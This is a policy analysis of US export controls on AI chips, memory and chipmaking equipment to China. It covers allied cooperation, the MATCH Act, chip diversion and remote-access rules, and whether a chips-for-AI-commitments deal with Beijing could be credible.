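In August 2025, while Beijing was warning companies against buying the H20, it was asking Washington to ease controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Beijing complained that American controls kept Chinese companies from making their own AI chips, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Turning away the finished chip while asking for a component is what one would expect from a government that wants a domestic chip industry and is prepared to use foreign suppliers to get it.

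Beijing would probably still accept memory. Chinese chipmakers are short of it, and imported memory would go into Huawei's processors instead of competing with them. Beijing would still fear a cutoff, since every new processor needs more memory, but Chinese companies could stockpile it. Chipmaking machines should be even more welcome because they keep producing for years, though they need parts and service.

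For the United States, the difference lies in what China would have left if the deal collapsed:

- If Washington had sold finished chips, China would keep those chips, but Huawei would have lost customers to Nvidia in the meantime.
- If Washington had allowed sales of memory, Huawei would have sold more processors, improved its software and won more users, and would be looking for one missing part.
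- If Washington had allowed sales of machines, China would have the factories.

One insider told the *Financial Times* that relaxing the controls China complained about "would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC." Nvidia would gain nothing and face a stronger competitor, and Washington would have less to offer in the next negotiation.

The United States would lose relatively little by offering H200s, but Beijing has let in only a small share of those on offer. Beijing would probably be more receptive to memory, but that would help China do without American chips altogether. An American negotiator could reduce the damage by releasing memory in small amounts and stopping if China broke the deal, though Huawei would keep whatever it had gained by then.

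The offer might not stay attractive for long, either. Once CXMT can make enough usable high-bandwidth memory to supply Huawei, imported memory will threaten a Chinese company just as the H200 does now, and Beijing will have the same reason to keep it out.

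## Controls that depend on allied governments

The memory and machines that Beijing most wants come largely from companies outside the United States. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates advanced lithography. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon of Japan make other chipmaking equipment, and Japanese chemical companies supply most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's AI chips. American law covers much of this trade, but Washington needs the companies' home governments to help control some of it.

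### How American law applies to foreign goods

BIS's main tool is the foreign direct product rule. It has several versions, which all work in roughly the same way:

1. BIS lists certain American technology and software, such as the programs that engineers use to design chips.
2. A foreign-made item counts as a "direct product" if its maker used that technology or software, or made it in a plant whose major equipment came from them.
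3. The item must also be of a listed type, or be going to a listed buyer or use. An AI chip above the performance limits and bound for China qualifies.
4. If the item meets both tests, the seller needs a license from BIS, even if no American company takes part in the sale.
5. A seller that ships without a license risks fines and the loss of its own access to American technology.

Nearly every advanced chip that TSMC makes passes the first test. In 2020 BIS used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from manufacturing Huawei's chips.

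BIS also claims authority over foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25 percent by value. In October 2023 it lowered the threshold to zero for two older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands added the same models to its own control list in September 2024, and ASML began applying to the Dutch government instead of BIS for licenses to export them. The machines needed a license either way, but the Dutch government wanted to make the decision itself.

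Washington's position differs from one product to the next:

| Goods | What Washington can restrict by itself | What a sale to China needs from the ally |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Machines with American parts or technology, though BIS has exempted exports from the Netherlands from its main equipment rule | A Dutch license for listed models |
| Japanese equipment | The same, with a similar exemption for Japan | A Japanese license for listed types |
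| Japanese materials | Probably the least, because the chemistry relies less on American technology | A Japanese license for listed types |
| Korean high-bandwidth memory | Nearly all of it, under the direct product rule since December 2024 | Seoul's willingness to let the sale go ahead |
| AI chips made in Taiwan | Nearly all of them, under the direct product rule | A Taiwanese permit if the buyer is Huawei or SMIC |

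The United States could restrict Korean memory and Taiwanese chips without waiting for South Korea or Taiwan to pass matching laws, but it chose to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The October 2022 rules stopped American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese factories, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could keep selling. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding. That March, Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, wrote to the lower house that the Netherlands would control exports of the most advanced immersion lithography machines and some deposition equipment (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). Immersion machines print with deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water, and deposition equipment lays down thin films of material on a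 chip.

Schreinemacher would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries agree on lists of sensitive goods. But Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could have blocked the proposal. The Netherlands instead used an EU regulation that lets member states control additional goods for public security reasons. Japan's list, which added 23 types of equipment, took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch list took effect in September.

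The letter didn't mention China. Its stated aims were to prevent undesirable uses such as military ones, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. In a set of parliamentary questions and answers, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026) explain that EU law requires Dutch controls to be neutral between countries. Officials judge each application on its merits, and a control is not a ban. The United States, by contrast, presumes that sales of the most sensitive equipment to China should not happen.

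In practice the two policies differ most on older immersion machines and on maintenance. Van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, reports that the Netherlands restricts only part of ASML's immersion sales to China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* adds that ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while their American competitors are not.

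These machines need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at the factories. Some experts think the tools would stop working within a year without that staff. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly, and local companies could supply some of the parts. It expects Chinese etching and deposition tools to be good enough to replace foreign ones, though perhaps slower and in short supply. But China has no comparable replacement for ASML's lithography machines, the equipment it would find hardest to do without, and the Dutch government licenses those machines.

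### The MATCH Act

Congress is now trying to end these differences through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, the bill that China's Commerce Ministry attacked before the May 2026 summit. Its Senate sponsors, two from each party, want to keep China from buying "chokepoint" equipment that it can't build, according to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026).

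Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the Commerce and State departments would have 60 days to list the equipment and the Chinese factories that matter most. They would meanwhile press allies to adopt controls with the same practical effect as America's. After 150 days they would have to tell Congress which allies had done so. For any ally that had not, Commerce would have to do three things:

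- claim authority over its listed equipment and block sales of it to China;
- require licenses for servicing tools in the listed factories, and deny them;
- ban exports to those factories of anything that American law can be made to cover.

The bill defines that last category so broadly that it would cover almost any modern machine. It includes foreign goods with any American content, and goods containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology.

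The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If the president signed the Senate text at the end of December 2026, allies would have until late May 2027, or late August with the extension. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give them more time, with 240 days and an extension of up to 60. The House text would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates it by calling the bill nearly permanent.

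Lawmakers have already narrowed the House bill under pressure from allies and American companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that they dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve circuits at very low temperatures, but kept the one on immersion lithography. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 in April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants Congress to pass it.

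By early December, Congress was trying to attach the bill to the annual defense authorization act and hold a final vote before the holidays. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, writes that the bill looked unlikely to pass until new revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia chips through Singapore strengthened its supporters. He also expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law.

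The Dutch government has campaigned against the bill since the spring, including during a royal visit to the United States. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26 that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask the administration not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). On December 5, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would appeal directly to Congress.

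The Dutch have a lot of money at stake. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expected that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the MATCH Act could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by a tenth. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would come under the same pressure, but Japan has not mounted a comparable public campaign.

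China has prepared to punish companies that comply with the controls. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, told parliament that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own territory, and that Beijing has said it will list organizations and people that help carry out such laws. According to The Next Web, a separate regulation from April 2026, Order No. 834, authorizes more than 15 agencies to retaliate. ASML could face American penalties for servicing a Chinese factory and Chinese penalties for refusing.

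The bill is oddly designed for bargaining with Beijing. Its deadline applies to the Netherlands and Japan, and nothing China did within the 150 days would stop the new controls. ChinaTalk suggests that the administration might still negotiate over how strictly it enforced them. That would give Washington something to offer, but the Netherlands and Japan would first have to live with a law they opposed so that the United States could bargain with it.

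### The Siberian pipeline

The United States has tried before to impose its export controls on unwilling European allies. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies kept working on it, some with American designs. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made American-designed equipment under license. One licensee, Alsthom-Atlantique of France, could build the rotors for General Electric's turbines.

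Since 1950, the allies had met in Paris as CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Its members were Japan and the NATO countries except Iceland. CoCom had no treaty, its decisions had to be unanimous, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. Pipeline equipment was not on the lists, and the Europeans, who wanted Soviet gas, would not have agreed to add it, so Reagan bypassed the committee.

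Four European governments refused to comply. In August, Britain ordered several companies to ignore the American ban, and France ordered the local subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to ship its compressors. In September, a court in The Hague told Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to deliver the Soviet-bound equipment it had sold, because the United States had no authority over the contract. Washington punished some of the companies by cutting them off from American oil and gas technology. On November 13, less than five months after extending the ban, Reagan lifted it. He said the allies had agreed to work on a common policy for trade with the Soviet Union, though France denied being part of any bargain.

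According to ChinaTalk, the allies would have less reason to revolt than they did in 1982. American officials have been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and both governments already tolerate Washington's use of the direct product rule to stop smuggling through other countries. European leaders in 1982 also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas the MATCH Act would mainly hurt particular companies. The Dutch government would dispute the last point. Sjoerdsma told parliament that opposing the bill was "a matter of national interest," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

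The United States also has more power over ASML than it had over the pipeline companies. ASML gets many of the light sources for its lithography machines from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, and both versions of the bill would let Commerce restrict what foreign companies do with such components. Moreover, the Soviet Union could build its own compressors and turbines, even if they were worse. Washington might therefore win a confrontation like the one it lost in 1982. But it would need Japan's cooperation, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton makes similar light sources. A victory would also give every foreign toolmaker a reason to remove American parts from its products.

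### Missiles that allies had to host

Cold War weapons depended on allies too. NATO's 1979 plan called for 572 missiles in five countries: West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Each government had to accept them on its soil despite some of the largest protests in the country's history. The Dutch put off their decision until November 1985, and their 48 missiles never arrived because the INF Treaty came first.

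In one respect, it was easier to win allied support for the missiles than it is for chip controls. Woolf explains that some allies had begun to doubt whether the United States would defend Europe once Soviet missiles could hit American cities, so the new weapons addressed a European worry as well as an American one. European governments have no similar interest in holding back Chinese AI. Reiners argues that the EU even benefits from Chinese competition with the leading American AI companies.

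An ally's refusal also did less damage during the Cold War than it would to the export controls. If the Dutch had permanently refused to host the missiles, NATO would have lost about 8 percent of the planned force, but the Soviet Union would not have gained any missiles. An ally that leaves the export controls can supply China. The Dutch government, for example, can license ASML to sell lithography machines to China, and each machine would help Chinese factories make the chips that the United States is withholding.

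The INF Treaty was between two governments, but it needed some allied help at the end. West Germany owned 72 older Pershing missiles, for which the United States held the warheads, and Moscow objected to them. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the two superpowers had destroyed their own intermediate-range missiles. The host countries also had to let Soviet inspectors onto the bases. The United States could still destroy its own missiles without Dutch or German approval.

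### What Washington can promise alone

AI chips are the easiest offer for the United States to deliver. BIS can license H200s or better chips and allow Chinese companies to rent computing power in American data centers. TSMC has a strong incentive to fill Nvidia's orders. High-bandwidth memory from South Korea is nearly as easy to deliver, since the main legal obstacle is an American rule, but Seoul could still object, and the manufacturers would need memory to spare.

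Washington can't promise China ASML's lithography machines. Tweede Kamer (2022), an earlier letter to the Dutch lower house, explains that national governments decide whether to grant export licenses, within rules agreed in the EU. Even if the United States dropped its objections, ASML would still need Dutch licenses, and the Dutch government would have to be satisfied that the sale met its three aims. The Dutch might well agree, given how much they dislike the MATCH Act. But China would be relying on a government outside the deal, so it could reasonably ask for the licenses before giving anything in return.

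The MATCH Act would make such an arrangement harder. If an ally tightened its rules to get American controls on its equipment lifted, and later loosened those rules, Commerce would have to restore the controls within 60 days of finding out. A president who asked the Dutch government to license machines as part of a bargain with Beijing could therefore trigger American controls on the same machines.

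Trivium China thinks Beijing would value a promise not to add new controls, but keeping that promise, too, is only partly under American control. Washington can leave its own rules alone and stop lobbying other governments, but the Netherlands or Japan might still tighten their rules for their own reasons. Chinese officials would then probably suspect American pressure even if there had been none.

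The United States could offer China AI chips without needing allied licenses, but it would still depend on allies to keep chipmaking machines out of China. It would be asking the Netherlands to give up sales of ASML's machines while Nvidia regained a market. ASML would have grounds to complain, and the Dutch government would have little reason to keep withholding the machines unless it had a say in the deal.

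## Controls that private firms carry out

The US Army controlled the Pershing II missiles that the United States destroyed under the INF Treaty. The US government has no comparable stock of AI chips to withhold from China or hand over. It can only bar private companies from making certain sales without a license, and those companies lose revenue when they comply. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government was relying on corporate compliance programs to stop diversion, and that restricted chips were still reaching China.

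### From the designer to the data center

Suppose that a cloud company in Singapore orders Nvidia chips for a data center in Malaysia. At least five companies have a part in the order, and their duties differ:

1. Nvidia designs the chip and chooses which server makers and cloud companies to supply. It has to screen its buyers and get a license for any restricted sale that it makes itself.
2. TSMC manufactures the processor. It has to check who designed it, so that a company like Huawei can't order AI chips under another name. Companies that package chips have a similar duty.
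3. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro builds the chips into computers, often eight to a server, and ships them. In law it is often the exporter, so it screens the buyer and applies for the license.
4. The Singapore company imports the servers. It may not send them on to China without a license. Since November 2026 it has also needed one to start renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.
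5. The data center's operator, if that is a different company, supplies the building and the electricity. It may need a license too, and it's well placed to notice if the servers never arrive.

BIS requires exporters to trace the final users of their goods, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. Tracing them is difficult because each company mainly deals with the next buyer in line, and some purchases are tiny. In one tender that C4ADS found, Shanghai Maritime University sought two restricted Nvidia A800 chips for a project on running a container terminal remotely.

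American law encourages companies to disclose their own violations but mostly doesn't require them to report a customer's. It forbids them to service or resell goods they know were exported illegally. A company that deliberately ignores the obvious counts as knowing, since otherwise a seller could protect itself by asking no questions. Even so, companies have a reason to ask too little, because too many questions may lose them a large customer and they may never get caught for asking too few.

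### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. That is more than three times the number of H200s he estimates have entered mainland China under the new American licenses.

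The rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. There were reasons to wonder whether Megaspeed met this condition. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When *New York Times* reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China.

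American officials also suspect that some of the chips physically went to China, which would have been illegal. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean officials that June, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). Late in 2025 the government asked Nvidia itself to audit Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's biggest customers in the region.

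Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. It told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had counted every one. The missing chips are therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but Nvidia's later count is hard to check because the company hasn't published how many chips it found on those visits.

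Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce also reportedly spent months holding up a proposal to blacklist Megaspeed, although Treasury Secretary Bessent and others wanted it to act. Grunewald says the lawyer asked officials what was going on, and the Justice Department then took over the investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had asked for the case and that its criminal investigation was continuing in November.

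Commerce may have given in to a powerful company, or it may have deferred to prosecutors, who often ask other agencies to hold off. The order of events fits both explanations. House Democrats have asked for records that might show whether officials mishandled the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on November 23, 2026, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The order also covers six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, two of them with Megaspeed in their names. Selling them goods covered by American export rules now requires a license, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will presumably refuse. BIS cited a "significant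 risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not say that any diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to buy new chips or spare parts, but it can't bring back any chips that have gone to China. A listing also doesn't always cover a company's affiliates. The Chinese server maker Inspur has been on the Entity List since 2023, but its California subsidiary, Aivres, was not listed. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation that found Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia in less than two years. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers.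 An Nvidia spokesman said the company does not support diversion and works with known partners to keep sales within the rules.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't legally buy. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to BIS's January 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014, when few people foresaw that a rented data center could be used to train an AI model that a government would want to control.

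In August 2026, BIS was reviewing how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the review to the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The new rule followed on November 16 and took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

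BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced AI chips, or to move them within or between foreign countries, when the sender knows they will go to a data center that serves certain companies on a large scale. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China. If a data center starts serving such companies after it has its chips, its owner or operator needs the license. BIS will judge applications case by case.

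The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data center reaches the limit with roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers of eight chips each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sites count together if a network lets them work as a single system.

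An operator could apparently get around the limit by serving Chinese customers from several unconnected sites, each with fewer than 760 H200s. This wouldn't help much with training a large model, which needs many chips working closely together, but it could be enough for running finished models. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move toward training models at home and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

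Data centers that were already over the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. If they keep serving Chinese customers without one, they "face future export restrictions." Owners that need next year's chips will probably take this threat seriously, but those that already have all the chips they want have less to lose.

The rule makes two other changes:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies and their subsidiaries there are exempt if the exporters report them, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says they must do every month. The American companies still need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.
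- Foreign chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not a restricted AI chip. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), they have to presume that it is one unless they can establish otherwise. The new rule removes some of the accepted ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips, now including Singapore and Malaysia. This should make it harder to repeat what Huawei did when it used little-known design firms to get processor parts from TSMC.

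The rule gives companies more to do because a shipment crosses a border once, while a rental can last for years, during which the customer can change owners or ask for more chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already argued in February that limits on remote access would make the controls depend more on compliance. The US government would have to track how customers use computing power as well as stop particular shipments.

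### How much gets through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand for 2024 alone. Newer estimates are higher, partly because they cover more years.

Epoch AI collected public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100). It then corrected for false or exaggerated claims and for undetected smuggling. To check the result, it made a separate estimate from the number of illicit sellers and the size of their deals, and the two overlap substantially. SoftwareSeni gives Epoch's range as 290,000 to 1.6 million by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000.

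The alleged 300,000 H100-equivalents equal a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made itself, so that supply must have been about 1.2 million. If Epoch's median is right, smuggled chips provided about 35 percent of the computing power installed in China, with a range from about 20 to 57 percent. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale diversion. Nanos and colleagues found that the Taiwanese servers China reports importing are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Many of these machines are ordinary servers that need no license. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia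 have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues believe that restricted chips reach China in even greater numbers through the United States itself.

SemiAnalysis's total for restricted Nvidia chips in China is more than 1.5 gigawatts. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for about a million H100s, which is within Epoch's range. The comparison is rough because SemiAnalysis's figure is a year more recent and includes newer chips that do more with the same power. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers.

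Grunewald estimates that smuggling and remote access together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. Rhodium's forecast for 2027 implies something similar. Rhodium expects strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, to raise the compute gap from 6x to 12x, leaving Chinese firms with about half the computing power they would otherwise have. The agreement is encouraging, but these estimates aren't fully independent. Epoch's resale figures draw on earlier work by Grunewald and Tim Fist, who also wrote the CNAS paper, and all of the researchers rely on many of the same news reports.

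### What weak enforcement does to the price of relief

Smuggling and renting chips can eliminate most of the value of relief from export controls. Suppose again that Chinese companies own 10 units of computing power and could use 30. If they can also smuggle 6 units and rent 8, they already have 24, so relief would add only 6 units instead of 20. Washington would be offering to abandon a control that appears to withhold 20 units, but Beijing would offer only concessions that match the 6 units it would gain.

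Smuggled chips are slightly worse than legal ones because buyers pay more, get no support from Nvidia and risk prosecution if they do business in the United States. Relief from the controls would therefore still be worth something to a company that can already get all the chips it needs. Unofficial prices for H200 servers had also tripled by October 2026, which suggests that smugglers can't meet demand. The controls do hold back Chinese companies, though less than they would without smuggling.

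American officials are also unsure how much China would gain from relief, because they don't know how much computing power is smuggled in. Epoch's highest estimate is more than five times its lowest. The Chinese government doesn't have a full count either, since smugglers hide from it too, but it can ask its largest AI companies how many chips they have. American negotiators could easily ask too much for relief that China barely needs, or too little for relief that it needs badly.

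Stricter enforcement would make the controls worth more in negotiations with China, and rented chips are the better place to start. If BIS makes a Malaysian data center drop its Chinese customers, they lose that computing power at once, whereas stopping a smuggler leaves China with the chips that have already arrived. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Beijing objects to most American controls in similar language, so the delayed and canceled business is better evidence that this one hurts.

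Because BIS decides on licenses case by case, it could also approve rentals as part of a deal. Before November, the rentals were legal, so it had no such approval to offer. The new rule also has gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Companies have to carry out relief too

An export license permits a sale but doesn't compel anyone to make it. If the United States promised China computing power, it would need Nvidia to reserve manufacturing capacity, server makers to ship and data center owners to sign contracts, and all of these companies might have better customers elsewhere. Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips in November, which shows that legal sales can stop without a new American ban.

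Companies can also respond to a restriction by doing more than the law requires. The November rule allows sales to Southeast Asia with a license, but Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four countries in the region, and Dell and Supermicro told customers that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects, and data center operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

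Some of these companies would resume business with Chinese customers faster than others. Nvidia has long wanted access to the Chinese market and could start selling again soon after a deal. A bank that lends for a data center needs years of rent to recover its money, so it has to believe that the relief will last. Many banks avoided Iran even after the United States lifted nuclear sanctions in 2016, and lenders might be similarly cautious about Chinese tenants. China could then keep its side of the deal and still get much less computing power than the deal seemed to promise.

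### Nvidia and the missile makers

Private companies also built Cold War weapons. Martin Marietta made the Pershing II, and General Dynamics made the ground-launched cruise missile. Contractors lobbied for their weapons, as Nvidia lobbies over chips, but the US government paid for the missiles and nobody could sell them to Moscow. Contractors earned money when the government went ahead with a weapon, while Nvidia earns money when the government lifts an export control.

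Huang has pressed for more sales to China for years. In Beijing in 2025, he said that "whatever we're allowed to sell in China will continue to get better and better," according to Quartz. Rhodium describes his aim as keeping China dependent on American computing power. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but he had dropped that position by the time he testified to the Senate in December 2026.

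Nvidia's lobbying may have contributed to the reversal on the H20 and the decision to allow the H200, though Trump had other motives, including the government's share of the revenue. China received both offers without making a commitment on AI. A Chinese official could reasonably decide to concede nothing and let Nvidia argue for relief. Washington issued the November rule despite the cost to Nvidia, which is some evidence against that strategy.

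A Cold War missile maker's lobbying made its weapon a more credible bargaining chip, because the United States seemed more likely to finish it, but also made the weapon harder to give up. Nvidia's lobbying against chip controls has nearly the opposite effect, making the controls easier to give up and harder to keep. A president who wanted to trade them for Chinese commitments on AI would have Nvidia's support for easing them, but the company would have no commercial reason to insist on the commitments.

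Private firms also carried out some Cold War controls, and some of those firms cheated. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk of Norway broke CoCom rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools and software for shaping submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine got its export license by describing the tools as a simpler model. The sales became public in 1987, the year of the INF Treaty, but they did not weaken the American position on missiles, because Moscow could not pay a company to remove Pershing II missiles from West Germany.

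## Whether a promise to lift controls can be believed

A deal to exchange chips for AI cooperation would take years to carry out. The whole time, China would have to restrain its AI companies and the United States would have to keep allowing chip sales. Each government would need to believe that the other would keep its side of the deal even after getting most of what it wanted.

### The commitment problem

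In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments ever fight, since war is costly for both sides and there should be some settlement that both prefer. He finds two main reasons why they may not reach one. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that the other side doesn't, and have reasons to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the settlement and no higher authority can make it keep its word. Both sides can foresee this, so they never make the deal.

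A trade involving chips can fail in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China gains 10 from a shipment of AI chips and the United States loses 4 by sending it. The United States gains 9 from a Chinese safety commitment, and China loses 6 by keeping it. The trade would leave China 4 better off and the United States 5 better off. But if the United States sends the chips first, China can keep them, drop the commitment and gain 10. If China acts first, the United States can withhold the chips and gain 9. Neither country wants to go first, so the trade doesn't happen.

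In Fearon's model, the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly. They distrust each other because of what each will later be able to do, so a friendship between two presidents doesn't solve the problem.

Fearon's main example is a declining state that faces a rising one. The rising state's chance of winning a war will soon increase from p₁ to p₂. After that it will demand more, and it can't bind itself now to hold back. Even if it concedes everything in dispute today, the declining state will still prefer to fight when

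δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the harm a war would do to the declining state, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the state gives to each period compared with the one before. If the state cares a lot about the future, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is tiny, because the state would suffer the harm from a war once but the harm from lost power in every later period.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one country develops superintelligent AI, and concludes that there is a significant risk of war. The risk in a chip deal is milder, since if one fails, the controls usually stay, but the problem is similar. If a president promised China chips through 2030, the United States might get so far ahead before then that it no longer needed Chinese cooperation.

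The danger for the United States is closer to another of Fearon's cases, in which a concession makes the other side stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. McGuire similarly objects that American chips could help China catch up.

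Fearon adds that this kind of problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer shifts the balance of power sharply. That makes chips look more tradable than islands, because the United States can sell them 10,000 at a time and would never have to risk much on a single shipment. Chipmaking machines are harder to divide this way, because a few of the right ones could remove a bottleneck for a whole factory.

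### What each side could take back

| Concession | Can the government that made it reverse it? | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| License for future AI chip sales | Yes | Days |
| AI chips already delivered | No | – |
| Missiles destroyed under inspection | Only by building new ones | Years |
| Chinese limits on AI models | Yes | Days, and outsiders may not notice |

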